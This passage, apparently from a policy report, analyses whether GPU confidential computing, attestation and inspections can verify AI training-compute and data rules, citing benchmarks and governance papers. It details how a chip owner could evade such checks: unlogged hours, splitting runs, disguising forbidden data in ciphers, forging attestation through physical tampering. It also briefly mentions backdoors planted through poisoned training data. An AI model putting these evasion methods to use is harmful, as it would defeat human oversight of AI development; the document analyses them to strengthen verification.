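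Training on several GPUs is the hardest case. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a common method in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and processes different data. After each step the GPUs have to combine their proposed changes to the weights. They do this in a ring:

1. Each GPU divides its changes into as many pieces as there are GPUs.
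2. It passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After n − 1 rounds among n GPUs, each GPU has the complete total for one piece.
3. The GPUs pass the totals around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until all of them have everything.

Four GPUs need six rounds of data exchange. If the wires between them are untrusted, the sender must encrypt the data and the receiver must decrypt it in every round. To save time, training software also starts these exchanges before it has finished computing, which produces many small messages, each with its own encryption and checking overhead.

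With four GPUs, Lee and colleagues found that a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across their models. For GPT-2-XL, a large version of GPT-2, it took 41.6 times as long, but combining the small messages into larger ones reduced that factor to 3.03. Customers using NVIDIA's eight-GPU release for the H100 avoid this slowdown because it leaves NVLink unencrypted, a choice these figures help explain.

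### What Blackwell changed

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, adds encryption of NVLink and, according to Chrapek and colleagues, of the GPU's memory. They couldn't test Blackwell's confidential mode in 2025 because no cloud service offered it yet. NVIDIA's first generally available release of the mode on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, worked as it first had on the H100, with one GPU per confidential virtual machine and a bounce buffer.

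The buffer was still in use in early 2026. Engineers are working on a replacement, Trusted I/O, which would let a GPU that has passed attestation read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe connection itself in February 2026, and that more is planned.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, and they measured speed without testing whether the protection holds. Their method was careful, though. They ran each test on the same server with eight B200s, once with confidential computing on and once with it off, changing nothing else.

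| Work on B200 GPUs | Slowdown with the mode on |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 8 GPUs | about 3% |
| The same model on 4 GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests, Qwen3-8B, 1 GPU, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Answering requests, Qwen2.5-72B, 1 GPU, modified software | about 1% |
| Training an in-house model with 41 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 13% |
| Training an in-house mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 11% |

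Unmodified software runs slower than modified software because the mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU tells the GPU to start a small program. Producing one more word for every user can take 180 such instructions. In a test program that sent them one by one, each step took 2.41 times as long with the mode on. When Asad and Grunseid combined the instructions into one, each step took 1.04 times as long. Software also lost time waiting for each result to come back through the buffer, which they fixed by moving the copying to a separate thread.

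The training slowdown is harder to remove because it comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Encryption on NVLink cut the data rate by 10% to 18% and made very short messages take about four times as long. The slowdown rose to 24% in a training run that used 8-bit numbers, which speed up the arithmetic and so make communication a larger share of the time.

Blackwell's overhead of 11% to 13%, not counting any snapshots or repeated training, falls between the 1% and 20% overheads that Shavit compared. It is far lower than the 3.03 times that remained in Lee and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different models and software, so the difference doesn't come from the hardware alone.

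All these tests took place inside one server. The mode blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers on Blackwell too, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how that affects performance. The 13% figure is therefore probably too low for a run across thousands of servers.

### The operator decides whether the mode is on

The operator can switch the H100's confidential-computing mode on and off through either the hypervisor or the server's remote-maintenance controller. Nertney describes a server with four GPUs on which the hypervisor can change any one GPU's setting as needed.

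An operator's ability to leave confidential-computing mode off does not harm a cloud customer. The customer requests an attestation report from the GPU before sending any data. The check works because the customer can withhold its data and use another provider if the mode is off.

The prover already has the chips, the data and the training program, so a verifier has nothing to withhold, and the prover can train with confidential-computing mode off. The H100 does not require the mode for ordinary work, and NVIDIA calls the off setting standard operation. A prover could also switch the mode on just to answer a verifier's challenge, but would need to reset the GPU each time.

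A chip with confidential mode turned off is poor evidence of cheating, because honest developers have good reason not to use the mode. It would slow their training, and on the H100 it would make large runs close to impossible. The verifier could require every chip in the directory to run in confidential mode and treat any chip without a valid report as suspect, but honest developers would reasonably object.

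NVIDIA could instead write firmware that works only with the mode on. This would turn an optional protection for customers into a restriction on owners, and NVIDIA would need a reason to impose it.

### The mode disables the performance counters

GPUs have counters that record how the hardware is used, and programmers read them to find out why a program is slow. These counts would also be useful to a monitor checking compliance with rules that limit a run's total compute.

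The H100 disables its performance counters when confidential-computing mode is fully on because, as Nertney explains, somebody could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. The developer-tools setting makes them available again, but only for testing.

The same is true of Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools could no longer trace programs on the GPU, and that one standard timing function sometimes returned negative numbers. They worked around these problems by using a clock on the GPU and measuring total output. They could still record power draw and how busy the GPU was, from which a monitor could tell that a chip was heavily used but not what it was computing.

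The verifier therefore can't get a trustworthy count with the mode on or off. The counters work when it is off, but the prover's software reads them and can report any number. Turning the mode on lets the GPU sign a report that the prover can't forge, but the report contains no count.

This conflict looks easier to solve than the question of who controls the switch. The danger Nertney describes comes from watching a program closely as it runs. A single monthly total would reveal much less, and firmware could put only that total in the signed report and keep the counters hidden.

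### How much of the first premise holds

NVIDIA released its first GPU generation with confidential computing only in 2022, so nearly all of the AI chips in Shavit's estimate for that year lacked it. In January 2024, CNAS described much of the required functionality as widely deployed. That was true of firmware checks on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, but not of attestation and confidential computing, which the H100 supported in hardware but for which NVIDIA hadn't yet finished the software.

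Even after the release, not every H100 owner could use confidential computing, because the server's CPU also has to support confidential virtual machines. In April 2024, NVIDIA listed only AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids as supported. Owners with any other CPU would have had to move the H100 to a different server.

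## From knowing the code to knowing the training run

Suppose confidential computing had no practical limits, so a developer could train a very large model with it on and every server could prove which programs it had loaded. Contrary to the third premise, a verifier might still not know what the developer had trained, because attestation identifies code, while the rules concern how the code was used, such as how many operations a run took or which data went in.

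### The best case: a program that signs its own record

CNAS described a kind of verification in which a chip's user makes a claim about a training run, such as how much computing it took or which dataset it used, and another party can check the claim without seeing the user's data. A TEE makes this possible because the machine's operator can't alter the program inside it. For a limit on compute, the check could go as follows:

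1. The developer and the verifier agree on a training program that counts its own operations, and the verifier reads the source code.
2. The developer runs the program in a confidential virtual machine that records the program's hash, so the hash appears in the CPU's report.
3. At the end of the run the program writes a short statement, such as "4 × 10^25 operations on the dataset with hash D", and puts a hash of the statement in the report's free field.
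4. The verifier checks the CPU's signature and the program's hash, then reads the total.

The developer's data and weights stay secret, and the total is credible because it comes from code that the verifier has read. CNAS had in mind rules such as the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and also covered models trained on biological sequence data. For claims about data, CNAS suggested also using the protocol of Choi and colleagues, which checks a run's checkpoints for traces of the claimed data. So even in CNAS's account, a TEE signature might be only part of the evidence.

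Something similar has already been done with safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with the developer Anthropic and with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. In this kind of test, the developer encrypts the model and the tester encrypts the test questions. Each gives access only to a program that both have inspected, running on particular hardware. The tester can't copy the weights, the developer can't prepare for the questions, and the program outputs little more than the result. A safety test is an easier case than a large training run, though, because it involves one finished model, a short program and far fewer chips.

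### What the prototypes have signed

An auditor who receives a finished model normally can't be sure it came from the claimed inputs, as the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* points out.

In 2023, Mithril Security, a company that makes privacy tools for AI, built AICert, an early open-source tool for recording how a model was trained. AICert sets up a cloud server whose TPM records the software as it loads. It then adds hashes of the training inputs and the final weights to the TPM's last two registers, and the TPM signs the whole record. According to Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, the tool takes the training procedure from a configuration file for Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning language models. The signed model card covers the code and the compute usage, which is close to the record needed to enforce a compute limit.

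Anyone who has the training files can hash them and compare the results with the certificate. But Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains that the certificate proves only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, so somebody else has to check what the code and data contain. The overview gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the training code or poisoned data could put into the model. AICert would still certify that model. Anyone relying on the certificate must also trust the cloud provider, among other parties, which is reasonable when a small company rents a server but less so when the prover owns the data center.

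Other prototypes differ mainly in who observes the training:

- **A platform.** *AIBoMGen* (2026) is an open-source training platform that produces a signed bill of materials for every job. It hashes the datasets, the starting model, the settings, the software environment, and the finished model with its logs. The platform itself is the neutral observer and root of trust, so the method fits a developer who trains on someone else's system. If the prover ran the platform, nobody neutral would be left.
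- **Several owners of data.** *VerifiableFL* (2024) deals with federated learning, in which organizations such as competing banks train one model together while each keeps its own data. One of them might skip an agreed step, such as removing personal information, or deliberately add prohibited data. The system has to detect such departures during training, because a single signature at the end would come too late.
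- **A program on the trainer's machine.** Developers can add the step-by-step recording software by Liu and Sharma to an existing training program with a few lines of Python. The record is too large to keep on the training machine, so the software streams it to the verifier during the run. That would be a problem for secure data centers with no outside connection.

These systems show that a program can tie a model to its inputs with modest overhead, at least on a small scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness and placed TEE attestation of work on AI chips among those that still need research and development, mainly because the GPU mode couldn't span several chips. NVIDIA has so far lifted that limit only within a single server.

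### General-purpose software runs any script

Researchers usually write training code in Python, whose interpreter reads and runs the script. If a server's report covers only the interpreter and the usual machine-learning libraries, its measurements are the same whether the script trains a model or processes payroll.

Measurement could also cover the script, its settings and everything it loads, but the script could still fetch new instructions while it runs. For example, it might do ordinary training for 10,000 steps and then download a second script that nobody measured. A developer could prevent this by packing everything into one sealed disk image and blocking other sources of code. This would require only existing software tools and no new chip, but it would make research less convenient.

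Even with the complete code, a verifier can't judge a job by its inputs and outputs alone. A prover could declare a weather model and hide the weights of a forbidden language model in the digits of the forecast files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that the chips' system software also check what happens inside the job. When loading a job, the prover would have to state whether it is training or inference (using a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software would compare these claims with the code and the movement of data. During training, for instance, the chips repeatedly combine their proposed changes to the weights, so the declared weights should be involved in those exchanges.

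The software could sign a certificate if it confirmed the claims, or log the evidence for a later check in a trusted cluster. The central task is finding the real code, weights and data when the prover is trying to disguise them, which the paper lists as an open research problem.

### From a hash to a rule

A hash of the training program doesn't show whether the run stayed below a compute limit. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is below 10^25, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. Doubling the text to 20 trillion tokens changes one number in the settings and leaves the program identical, but it raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which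 is over the threshold.

This gap is fairly easy to close if the attested program signs the model's size and the number of tokens along with the hashes. Regulators now mostly have to take the developer's word. Ansari found that neither the EU's law nor the American order, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, included an independent way to check the reported figure.

The rule also has to define which operations count. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. A formula based on the model's design counts these operations once, but the chip performs them twice. Even if the developer is honest, a run might therefore be under the limit by the formula, at 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and over it by a counter on the chip, at 1.2 × 10^25.

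Such a counter would make the total independent of the training program, but nobody has yet built one for governance. Ansari compares three designs:

- Engineers could spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would contain fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- They could put a separate processor in a protected enclosure, where it would watch everything entering and leaving the AI chip.
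- They could reuse the performance counters that the H100 already has. This is the cheapest way and, in Ansari's judgment, the weakest against a dishonest owner, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging.

Rules about training data are harder to check with a hash. Suppose a treaty forbids training on code that exploits security holes. A dataset's hash doesn't reveal its content, so the verifier needs a second program that reads the dataset and signs a result, such as "no document flagged", along with the hashes of the dataset and of the program itself. Researchers have proposed attested property cards that work this way. The signature shows that the scan took place, but not that the scanner caught everything the treaty forbids. A prover could rewrite the forbidden code in a simple cipher that the scanner misses and the model learns to read.

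*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several checks for disguised data. A verifier could compare the frequency of different tokens with what is normal for that kind of text, or measure how well an existing model predicts the text. It could also ask the prover to show where a random sample of the data came from, for example by pointing to its place in a large public dataset. All of these checks can fail, since unusual data may be legitimate and a prover could have planted a message in the public dataset beforehand. Better software can raise the chance of detection, but deciding whether a text is forbidden still takes judgment, which a chip's signature can't provide.

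### Adding up thousands of partial records

A large run produces many records, which the verifier has to combine into one total. If each of the 6,125 servers in the 49,000-chip example signs one record per session and the developer restarts the run once a day, a 30-day run produces about 184,000 records. To add them up without gaps or double counting, the verifier has to know which records belong together. Each record would need an identifier for the run, the hashes of the weights at the start and end of the session, and a list of the chips that took part.

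No single server can confirm the whole list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* explains that a server's CPU can detect only its own connections, and a network switch only the devices attached to it. Cluster-management software tracks the whole system, but the operator controls that software. The workshop's participants thought that encrypting all traffic between chips might help, because only chips with the right keys could then join a run.

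Claims about data have a similar problem. Developers often split a model's layers among groups of chips, so that the first group processes the text and passes on only long lists of numbers. A chip in the middle of the model could accurately report everything it received without ever having handled the training text. Someone has to connect its record to the records of the chips that did, and the workshop report lists this as an open research question.

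A prover could also mix compliant and non-compliant chips. In a cluster of 1,000 chips, 990 might run the required firmware and sign correct records, while the other ten move data in and out without logging it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each compliant chip should require a certificate from every chip it works with. A host CPU could also list the identities of all chips in the cluster, which would reveal any added or omitted chip. Combining the chips' records is laborious, but engineers could do most of it with known cryptographic methods, provided that chipmakers support attestation and encrypted links across a whole cluster.

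### One run presented as several

A set of training records can mislead even if each record is accurate. Suppose a rule requires approval for runs above 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model for 3 × 10^25 operations, saves it, and starts a new run from the saved weights. After four runs of this size, the model has used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but each signed record shows only 3 × 10^25.

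If each record includes the hash of the weights it started from, the verifier can follow the chain back to a run that began with random numbers, and reject any record whose starting weights nobody can explain. That closes the gap for one developer with complete records. It gets harder when the developer starts from a model that somebody else published, because the rule then has to say whose operations count. Ansari lists further ways around a threshold that don't need false records:

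- A developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, and so acquire some of its abilities without repeating its training.
- It can train a model below the threshold and then enlarge it.
- It can use less compute in training and let the finished model compute for longer on each question.

Regulators would have to deal with these in the wording of the rule, whatever hardware they have.

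A prover can also split a run into smaller parallel runs. Two clusters could each train a copy of the same model on different data and regularly average their corrections. If a few compromised devices secretly carried the averages between the clusters, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes, the verifier would see two separate runs of half the size. The prover would need to tamper with only those few devices, instead of every chip. Checking a transcript would probably expose this. A verifier who repeated a segment of either run would get weights that differ from the recorded ones, because some of each correction came from data that the transcript doesn't mention.

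Ordinary progress in distributed training adds to the difficulty. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents and linked by normal internet connections. Such a run may involve several owners and cloud companies, none of which has all the records.

### Training, climate modeling or inference

Some AI chips do no AI work, and others only run finished models. A governance function has to distinguish these jobs from training, but firmware has little information for doing so. Training, inference and climate simulations all reach the GPU as small programs that multiply and add large blocks of numbers. Inference consists of roughly the first half of a training step, and the instructions contain no label for the type of job.

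The weights are hard to pick out for the same reason. To the firmware, a chip's 80 gigabytes of memory are just numbers at addresses the program chose. During training, those numbers include the data, intermediate results and corrections to the weights as well as the weights themselves. Shavit's stricter remedy was to run only code approved by a server the verifier trusts, which he compared to Apple's App Store approving programs for iPhones. He also thought developers of standard AI libraries might change them to store weights more predictably.

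Approving code in advance would establish where the weights are, but researchers change their code constantly, and every change would have to go through the server. An approved program could still train on forbidden data. For non-AI work, Shavit suggested that compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for the chip, could sign their output. A climate model, for example, could then be recognized as one. Alternatively, all chips could save occasional snapshots of memory and code, and inspectors could decide afterward which came from training. He considered inference the easiest case, since a verifier can trace a finished model's weights back to a training run.

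Until such methods exist, exempting some chips from logging, as Shavit proposed for non-AI work, education and small-scale research, could leave enough unlogged compute for a large training run. If a prover with 100,000 H100s could exempt 10% of them, those 10,000 chips could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, roughly two and a half times as many as the projected Chinchilla-1T run. Shavit thought that exempt chips might have restricted connections, so that nobody could combine them for a large run, but he left open how a verifier would confirm a data center's wiring. He also expected verifiers to use their leverage to shrink the exempt share over time.

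More recent work tries to recognize training from the outside, by its pattern of activity. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a frontier run should stand out because it uses many chips, keeps them running steadily near peak speed and sends regular traffic between them. The workshop report treats this classification as a separate task from counting compute or checking the content of a run, with its own technical requirements.

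Ansari cites a 2024 study by Lennart Heim and colleagues for the most encouraging result. Programs trained on records from a supercomputer at MIT identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The programs used power consumption and network traffic for whole clusters, and processor and memory activity for single machines. Another signal is the share of multiply-and-add operations among all instructions, which tends to be high in AI work.

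When large training runs are rare, a program that is 95% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are large training runs, and the program classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the large training runs, but it would also flag about 50 innocent jobs. Inspectors could handle these false alarms if a flag only led to a closer look, but not if it shut down the chips.

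The 95% figure also comes from users who had no reason to hide what they were running. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested these programs against disguised jobs, and that accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. A prover could add pointless calculations, vary the speed or imitate the traffic of a simulation. Ansari nevertheless considers classification that resists such tricks achievable in the near term, which looks optimistic without a systematic test. Power use alone is an even weaker signal. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, and a large climate simulation could draw as much.

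A verifier may do better to require the prover to show what a job was than to guess. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that simulations, like training runs, have checkpoints, so a trusted cluster could rerun a few randomly chosen steps of a declared climate simulation and compare the results. If the work isn't secret, the prover can let the verifier look at it. A government could also require that non-AI work run on other kinds of chips, though that would be expensive for laboratories that have already bought GPUs.

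### Hours that the records leave out

Everything described so far concerns recorded work. A prover might run a permitted job on all its chips for 20 hours a day, sign accurate records of it, and use the other four hours for a forbidden run that it doesn't record. The records alone would not reveal the second run.

For chips that the verifier knows about, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes four ways to make missing records visible. All of them depend on system software that the prover can't switch off:

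- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in protected storage. If it reports 230 and the prover hands over 212, 18 are missing.
- The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it has had power without a break, for example by returning a password that the verifier gave it at start-up.
- Every certificate states the chip-hours it covers, and the verifier compares the sum with the total that the prover's chips had available.
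- The chip slows down or stops unless the verifier confirms that it has received the latest certificates.

Engineers could build all of these, though the last would give the verifier power over the chip as well as information about it. Comparing chip-hours works only if the gap is very small. A prover with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its certificates cover 70 million, less than 3% is missing, and honest owners also lose chip-hours to repairs and idle time. Yet at full speed, the missing 2 million chip-hours come to 7.2 × 10^24 operations, enough to train PaLM nearly three times.

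If the verifier doesn't trust the chips' own records, it has to measure from outside. The same paper considers electricity meters and similar sensors on the servers, combined with a check that the declared jobs are real. The difficulty is that a chip's useful output can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of its theoretical peak, depending on the job and the programmers' skill. There are three ways to handle this, each with a weakness:

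| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Assume that declared jobs ran as efficiently as possible, and ask the prover to explain the remaining chip-hours | An honest but inefficient developer can't account for its time |
| Estimate the number of operations from the power used | The energy per operation depends on temperature, clock speed, the type of number and other details |
| Compare the pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared job should produce | A prover might find a way to get the same pattern from fewer chip-hours |

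A prover could also hide work from the power method by misreporting which job ran on which server. Suppose that one server's readings fit either 100 units of job A or 200 units of job B, while a second server's readings fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The prover could claim 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually do 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, hiding half of the work. The paper proposes rejecting combinations that waste capacity, such as this one, because an efficient prover would have put job B on the first server and job A on the second.

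### Chips that the verifier has never heard of

None of these methods covers chips in undeclared buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests chips that block forbidden work wherever they are, but this would require new tamper-proof hardware and would not cover chips already sold. Without such chips, the evidence has to come from other sources. Shavit relies on a directory that records chips from the factory onward. Ansari mentions infrared images, which can show the heat of an undeclared data center.

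People are another source of evidence. Large AI projects tend to employ hundreds of staff, and a secret data center also needs builders, electricity suppliers and accountants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the prover regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would be the same length, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. The verifier could ask the staff to check the prover's declarations against what they know of their own work, which might reveal a false record even if they had never heard of the violation. This needs no new technology, but a government that compartmentalized the work and chose loyal people might still avoid detection.

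## When the chip's owner is the one being checked

A training record is of little use if the chip's owner can forge it. The fourth premise is that secure boot, attestation and the other features resist attacks by that owner, who keeps the hardware in its own building. Whether they do depends on which attackers their designers had in mind.

### Two threat models

A threat model specifies who might attack a system, what the attacker can do, and which attacks the designer has chosen not to defend against. A chip can be secure under one threat model and insecure under another.

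Nertney counts "basic physical attacks", such as a recording device on the wires, among the threats that the H100's confidential-computing mode should resist, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a company that rents out servers and wants to keep its customers' trust. Under a treaty, almost every part of the situation is different:

| | Renting a GPU | Checking a training run |
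|---|---|---|
| Who needs assurance | The customer using the chip | A government outside the building |
| Who might cheat | The server's operator, or one of its staff | The chip's owner, perhaps with its government's help |
| Purpose of cheating | To read or change the customer's data | To make a false report look genuine |
| Access to the chip | Often brief, with colleagues who might notice | Years, in a building the owner controls |
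| Resources | Those of a company or an employee | Up to those of a state |

The prover can also choose which of its chips to attack. A thief in a cloud data center has to break into the particular server that holds the victim's data, but a prover with 100,000 chips can ruin a few dozen while it looks for a method that works.

Developers of blockchain services have faced the same problem, because they often run TEEs on machines that belong to strangers. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) describes the mismatch between this setting and current TEEs, which require trust in the manufacturer and trust that the people with physical access won't attack them.

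### Three settings

CNAS used "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a chip's governance mechanism, which could mean an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. Its three settings differ in how far the owner will go, and in whether it minds being caught:

- **Minimally adversarial.** The owner has little reason to interfere. A cloud company that has to report large training runs, and would lose more from a scandal than it could gain from a false report, is in this position.
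- **Covertly adversarial.** The owner would like to cheat but needs to look honest. A state might sign a treaty against models that write cyberweapons, accept inspections, and train such a model in secret.
- **Openly adversarial.** The owner doesn't care who finds out. A laboratory that bought smuggled chips and wants to disable their license check has already broken the rules.

Shavit designed his system for the second setting. He assumed a prover that cheats only if it can still appear compliant, which cryptographers call a "covert adversary". One example is a government that wants its rivals to stay bound by a limit on AI models that can hack. It would gain from breaking the limit alone, but if it were caught, its rivals would be free to break it too. Shavit pointed to the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors randomly check its missiles in return for certainty about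 American ones.

According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, deterring such a prover requires that the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceed the expected gain. The loss has to be only about 1.1 times the gain if inspectors would catch a run 92% of the time, as in the earlier example with four inspections a month, but ten times the gain if they would catch it 10% of the time.

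This reasoning fails if a state expects a lasting military advantage that no penalty could outweigh. Detection could also come too late. Under Shavit's calculation, inspectors would detect a run within a month of its end, by which time the prover has the finished weights and can copy them unnoticed. A covert adversary could then violate the rules openly. Shavit proposed setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the size that matters and inspecting continuously, so that inspectors find the run before it ends, but this requires inspecting more chips.

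### Broken seals and locked boxes

A tamper-evident device shows permanent signs of interference. A tamper-proof device prevents interference, or at least stops working before the attacker gets anything useful. CNAS considered tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step that would be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Tamper-proofing would come with later chips and make inspections less necessary.

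Evidence of tampering can be enough against a covert adversary, which has to avoid being caught with a broken seal. It does nothing against a laboratory with smuggled chips, because no inspector will ever visit. The export controls that CNAS mainly wrote about therefore need stronger hardware than a treaty whose members accept inspections.

Ansari reached a similar conclusion by sorting attackers according to their means:

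| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the hardware has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding license fees or reports | Mostly software: altered firmware where secure boot is weak, disguised jobs, flaws in a license check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| A well-funded group in a permissive country | Some physical attacks, using equipment on the open market | The same |
| A state | Laboratory work on individual chips, or sabotage of their design or manufacture | Leave evidence that somebody can find later |

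Ansari thought existing features, including the H100's signed firmware and root of trust, could in principle deal with the first group. But he cited RAND's finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

States have the skills to defeat a single chip, but Ansari argued that they couldn't afford to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. The H100's design supports this argument because each chip has its own identity key. A prover who extracted one key could forge reports only for that chip, so hiding the 49,000-chip run from the earlier example would mean repeating the work 49,000 times. A flaw shared by all the chips would remove this protection. Ansari considered supply-chain sabotage, which could put such a flaw into an entire production run, the more serious threat from states.

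### What the proposers conceded

Neither CNAS nor Shavit claimed that existing features could withstand a determined owner. CNAS wrote that the features needed hardening before anyone relied on them in settings such as export enforcement. It recommended that the US government hire teams to attack the mechanisms, offer a public prize for finding security flaws in AI chips already on sale, and relax export rules for each chip only as far as its security justified. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise called for techniques that resist tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

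Shavit thought that remote attestation might deter most provers. But he considered it common knowledge among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware, so his design sends inspectors to examine a sample of chips.

Events have proved him right. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the attestation of the TEEs in current server processors. Intel and AMD responded that such attacks fall outside their products' threat models, and NVIDIA had already excluded them from its own in 2023. That position is consistent, and many cloud customers can accept it, but a verifier can't, because the excluded attackers include the party it wants to check. The host CPU's report is also the part of the evidence that can cover the developer's training program,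 so a forged report would remove most of the value of attested training records.

### Whether inspection restores the guarantee

Shavit argues for inspection on the grounds that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide afterward, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. Even if a prover sends a false report over the network, an inspector can still find the altered chip in the prover's data center.

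Sampling works for altered chips as it does for weight snapshots. In the earlier example, a prover who altered every chip in the run would have altered 49% of its stock. The number of chips to inspect then depends on how often an inspector recognizes the damage:

| Chance that an inspector recognizes an altered chip | Chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
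| 10% | 46 |
| 1% | 469 |

Even mediocre inspectors would therefore have a good chance of detecting tampering in a large run, as long as their mistakes are independent. But if the prover had an attack whose traces nobody knew to look for, inspectors would miss it on every chip, and more inspections wouldn't help. Inspectors would also have to examine the whole server, because tampering with the host processor can falsify the evidence too.

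To recognize tampering, an inspector has to know what an untouched chip looks like inside. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) found that the complexity of chipmaking makes hardware integrity hard to verify, and it recommended combining several techniques because no single one protects that integrity sufficiently. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, identifies the lack of hardware auditability as the biggest problem. Hardware auditability is an outsider's ability to check what is physically in a chip.

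A prover could also get rid of the evidence by reporting that the altered chips had failed and been scrapped. To prevent this, the verifier would have to track each chip until it is destroyed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests doing this for random samples. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as auditors do with missing accounts.

Ambiguous findings are harder to handle. A hash may fail to match because of cheating, a software error, or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a prover is less deterred from cheating if it can always blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. The two sides would have to learn from tests which faults are common and agree in advance on how to investigate the rest.

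Shavit expected each inspector to check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. That leaves time to read a chip's serial number and log, but probably not to examine it in a laboratory. If each chip took a full day, his worldwide scheme would need about 1,000 inspectors instead of 232.

Some examinations might also destroy the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, taking apart 60 chips a year to catch very large runs by one owner would cost the prover $1.8 million, which is little for a prover whose 100,000 chips are worth $3 billion. Catching smaller runs anywhere in the world would be far more expensive, because taking apart all 232,000 chips in the worldwide sample would cost about $7 billion a year.

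The fourth premise is false if it means that chips can prove it by themselves. With inspections, a weaker version may hold, namely that an owner who wants to stay undetected can't safely tamper with thousands of chips, provided the inspectors know every kind of tampering the owner might use. If the owner doesn't mind being caught, the existing features only make tampering slower and more expensive.

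### The case against relying on the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, is more pessimistic about on-chip features. It describes their security problems as "severe" and "unsolved", and supports this with several observations:

- In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel Trusted Platform Module, despite its high security certification.
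- Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies.
- Chipmakers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and NVIDIA stated that it had no program of rewards for people who report flaws.
- Security competes with speed and release dates, because the same chip has to run the AI work and check it.
- Manufacturers can fix some firmware after a sale, but usually not the hardware. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

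Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the known failures come from other companies' products, and the number of flaws found partly reflects how hard people searched. The working paper states that leading AI chips have no region devoted only to security, yet Gu and colleagues found two processors in the H100, the FSP and SEC2, that appear to do security work. The working paper acknowledges that some track records have improved, since publicly known methods can no longer break secure boot on an up-to-date iPhone. It allows that existing features might prove secure enough, but expects that without a major effort they will have flaws that let owners get around them.

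One response is to redesign the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that the same researchers' earlier proposal, a firmware off-switch, could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure. The new design, mentioned earlier, has thousands of small security blocks that each check for authorization separately. Ansari doubted that the planned 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once engineers added defenses against physical attacks. The design also applies only to future chips, not to those already in data centers.

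### Checking from outside

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also describes two ways of collecting evidence with devices separate from the AI chips. One is a network tap, which copies data that the chips exchange. The other uses sensors, such as the electricity meters discussed earlier. Sensors could also record temperature and electromagnetic emissions. If the evidence comes from these devices, it no longer matters much whether a prover can make its chips sign a false report.

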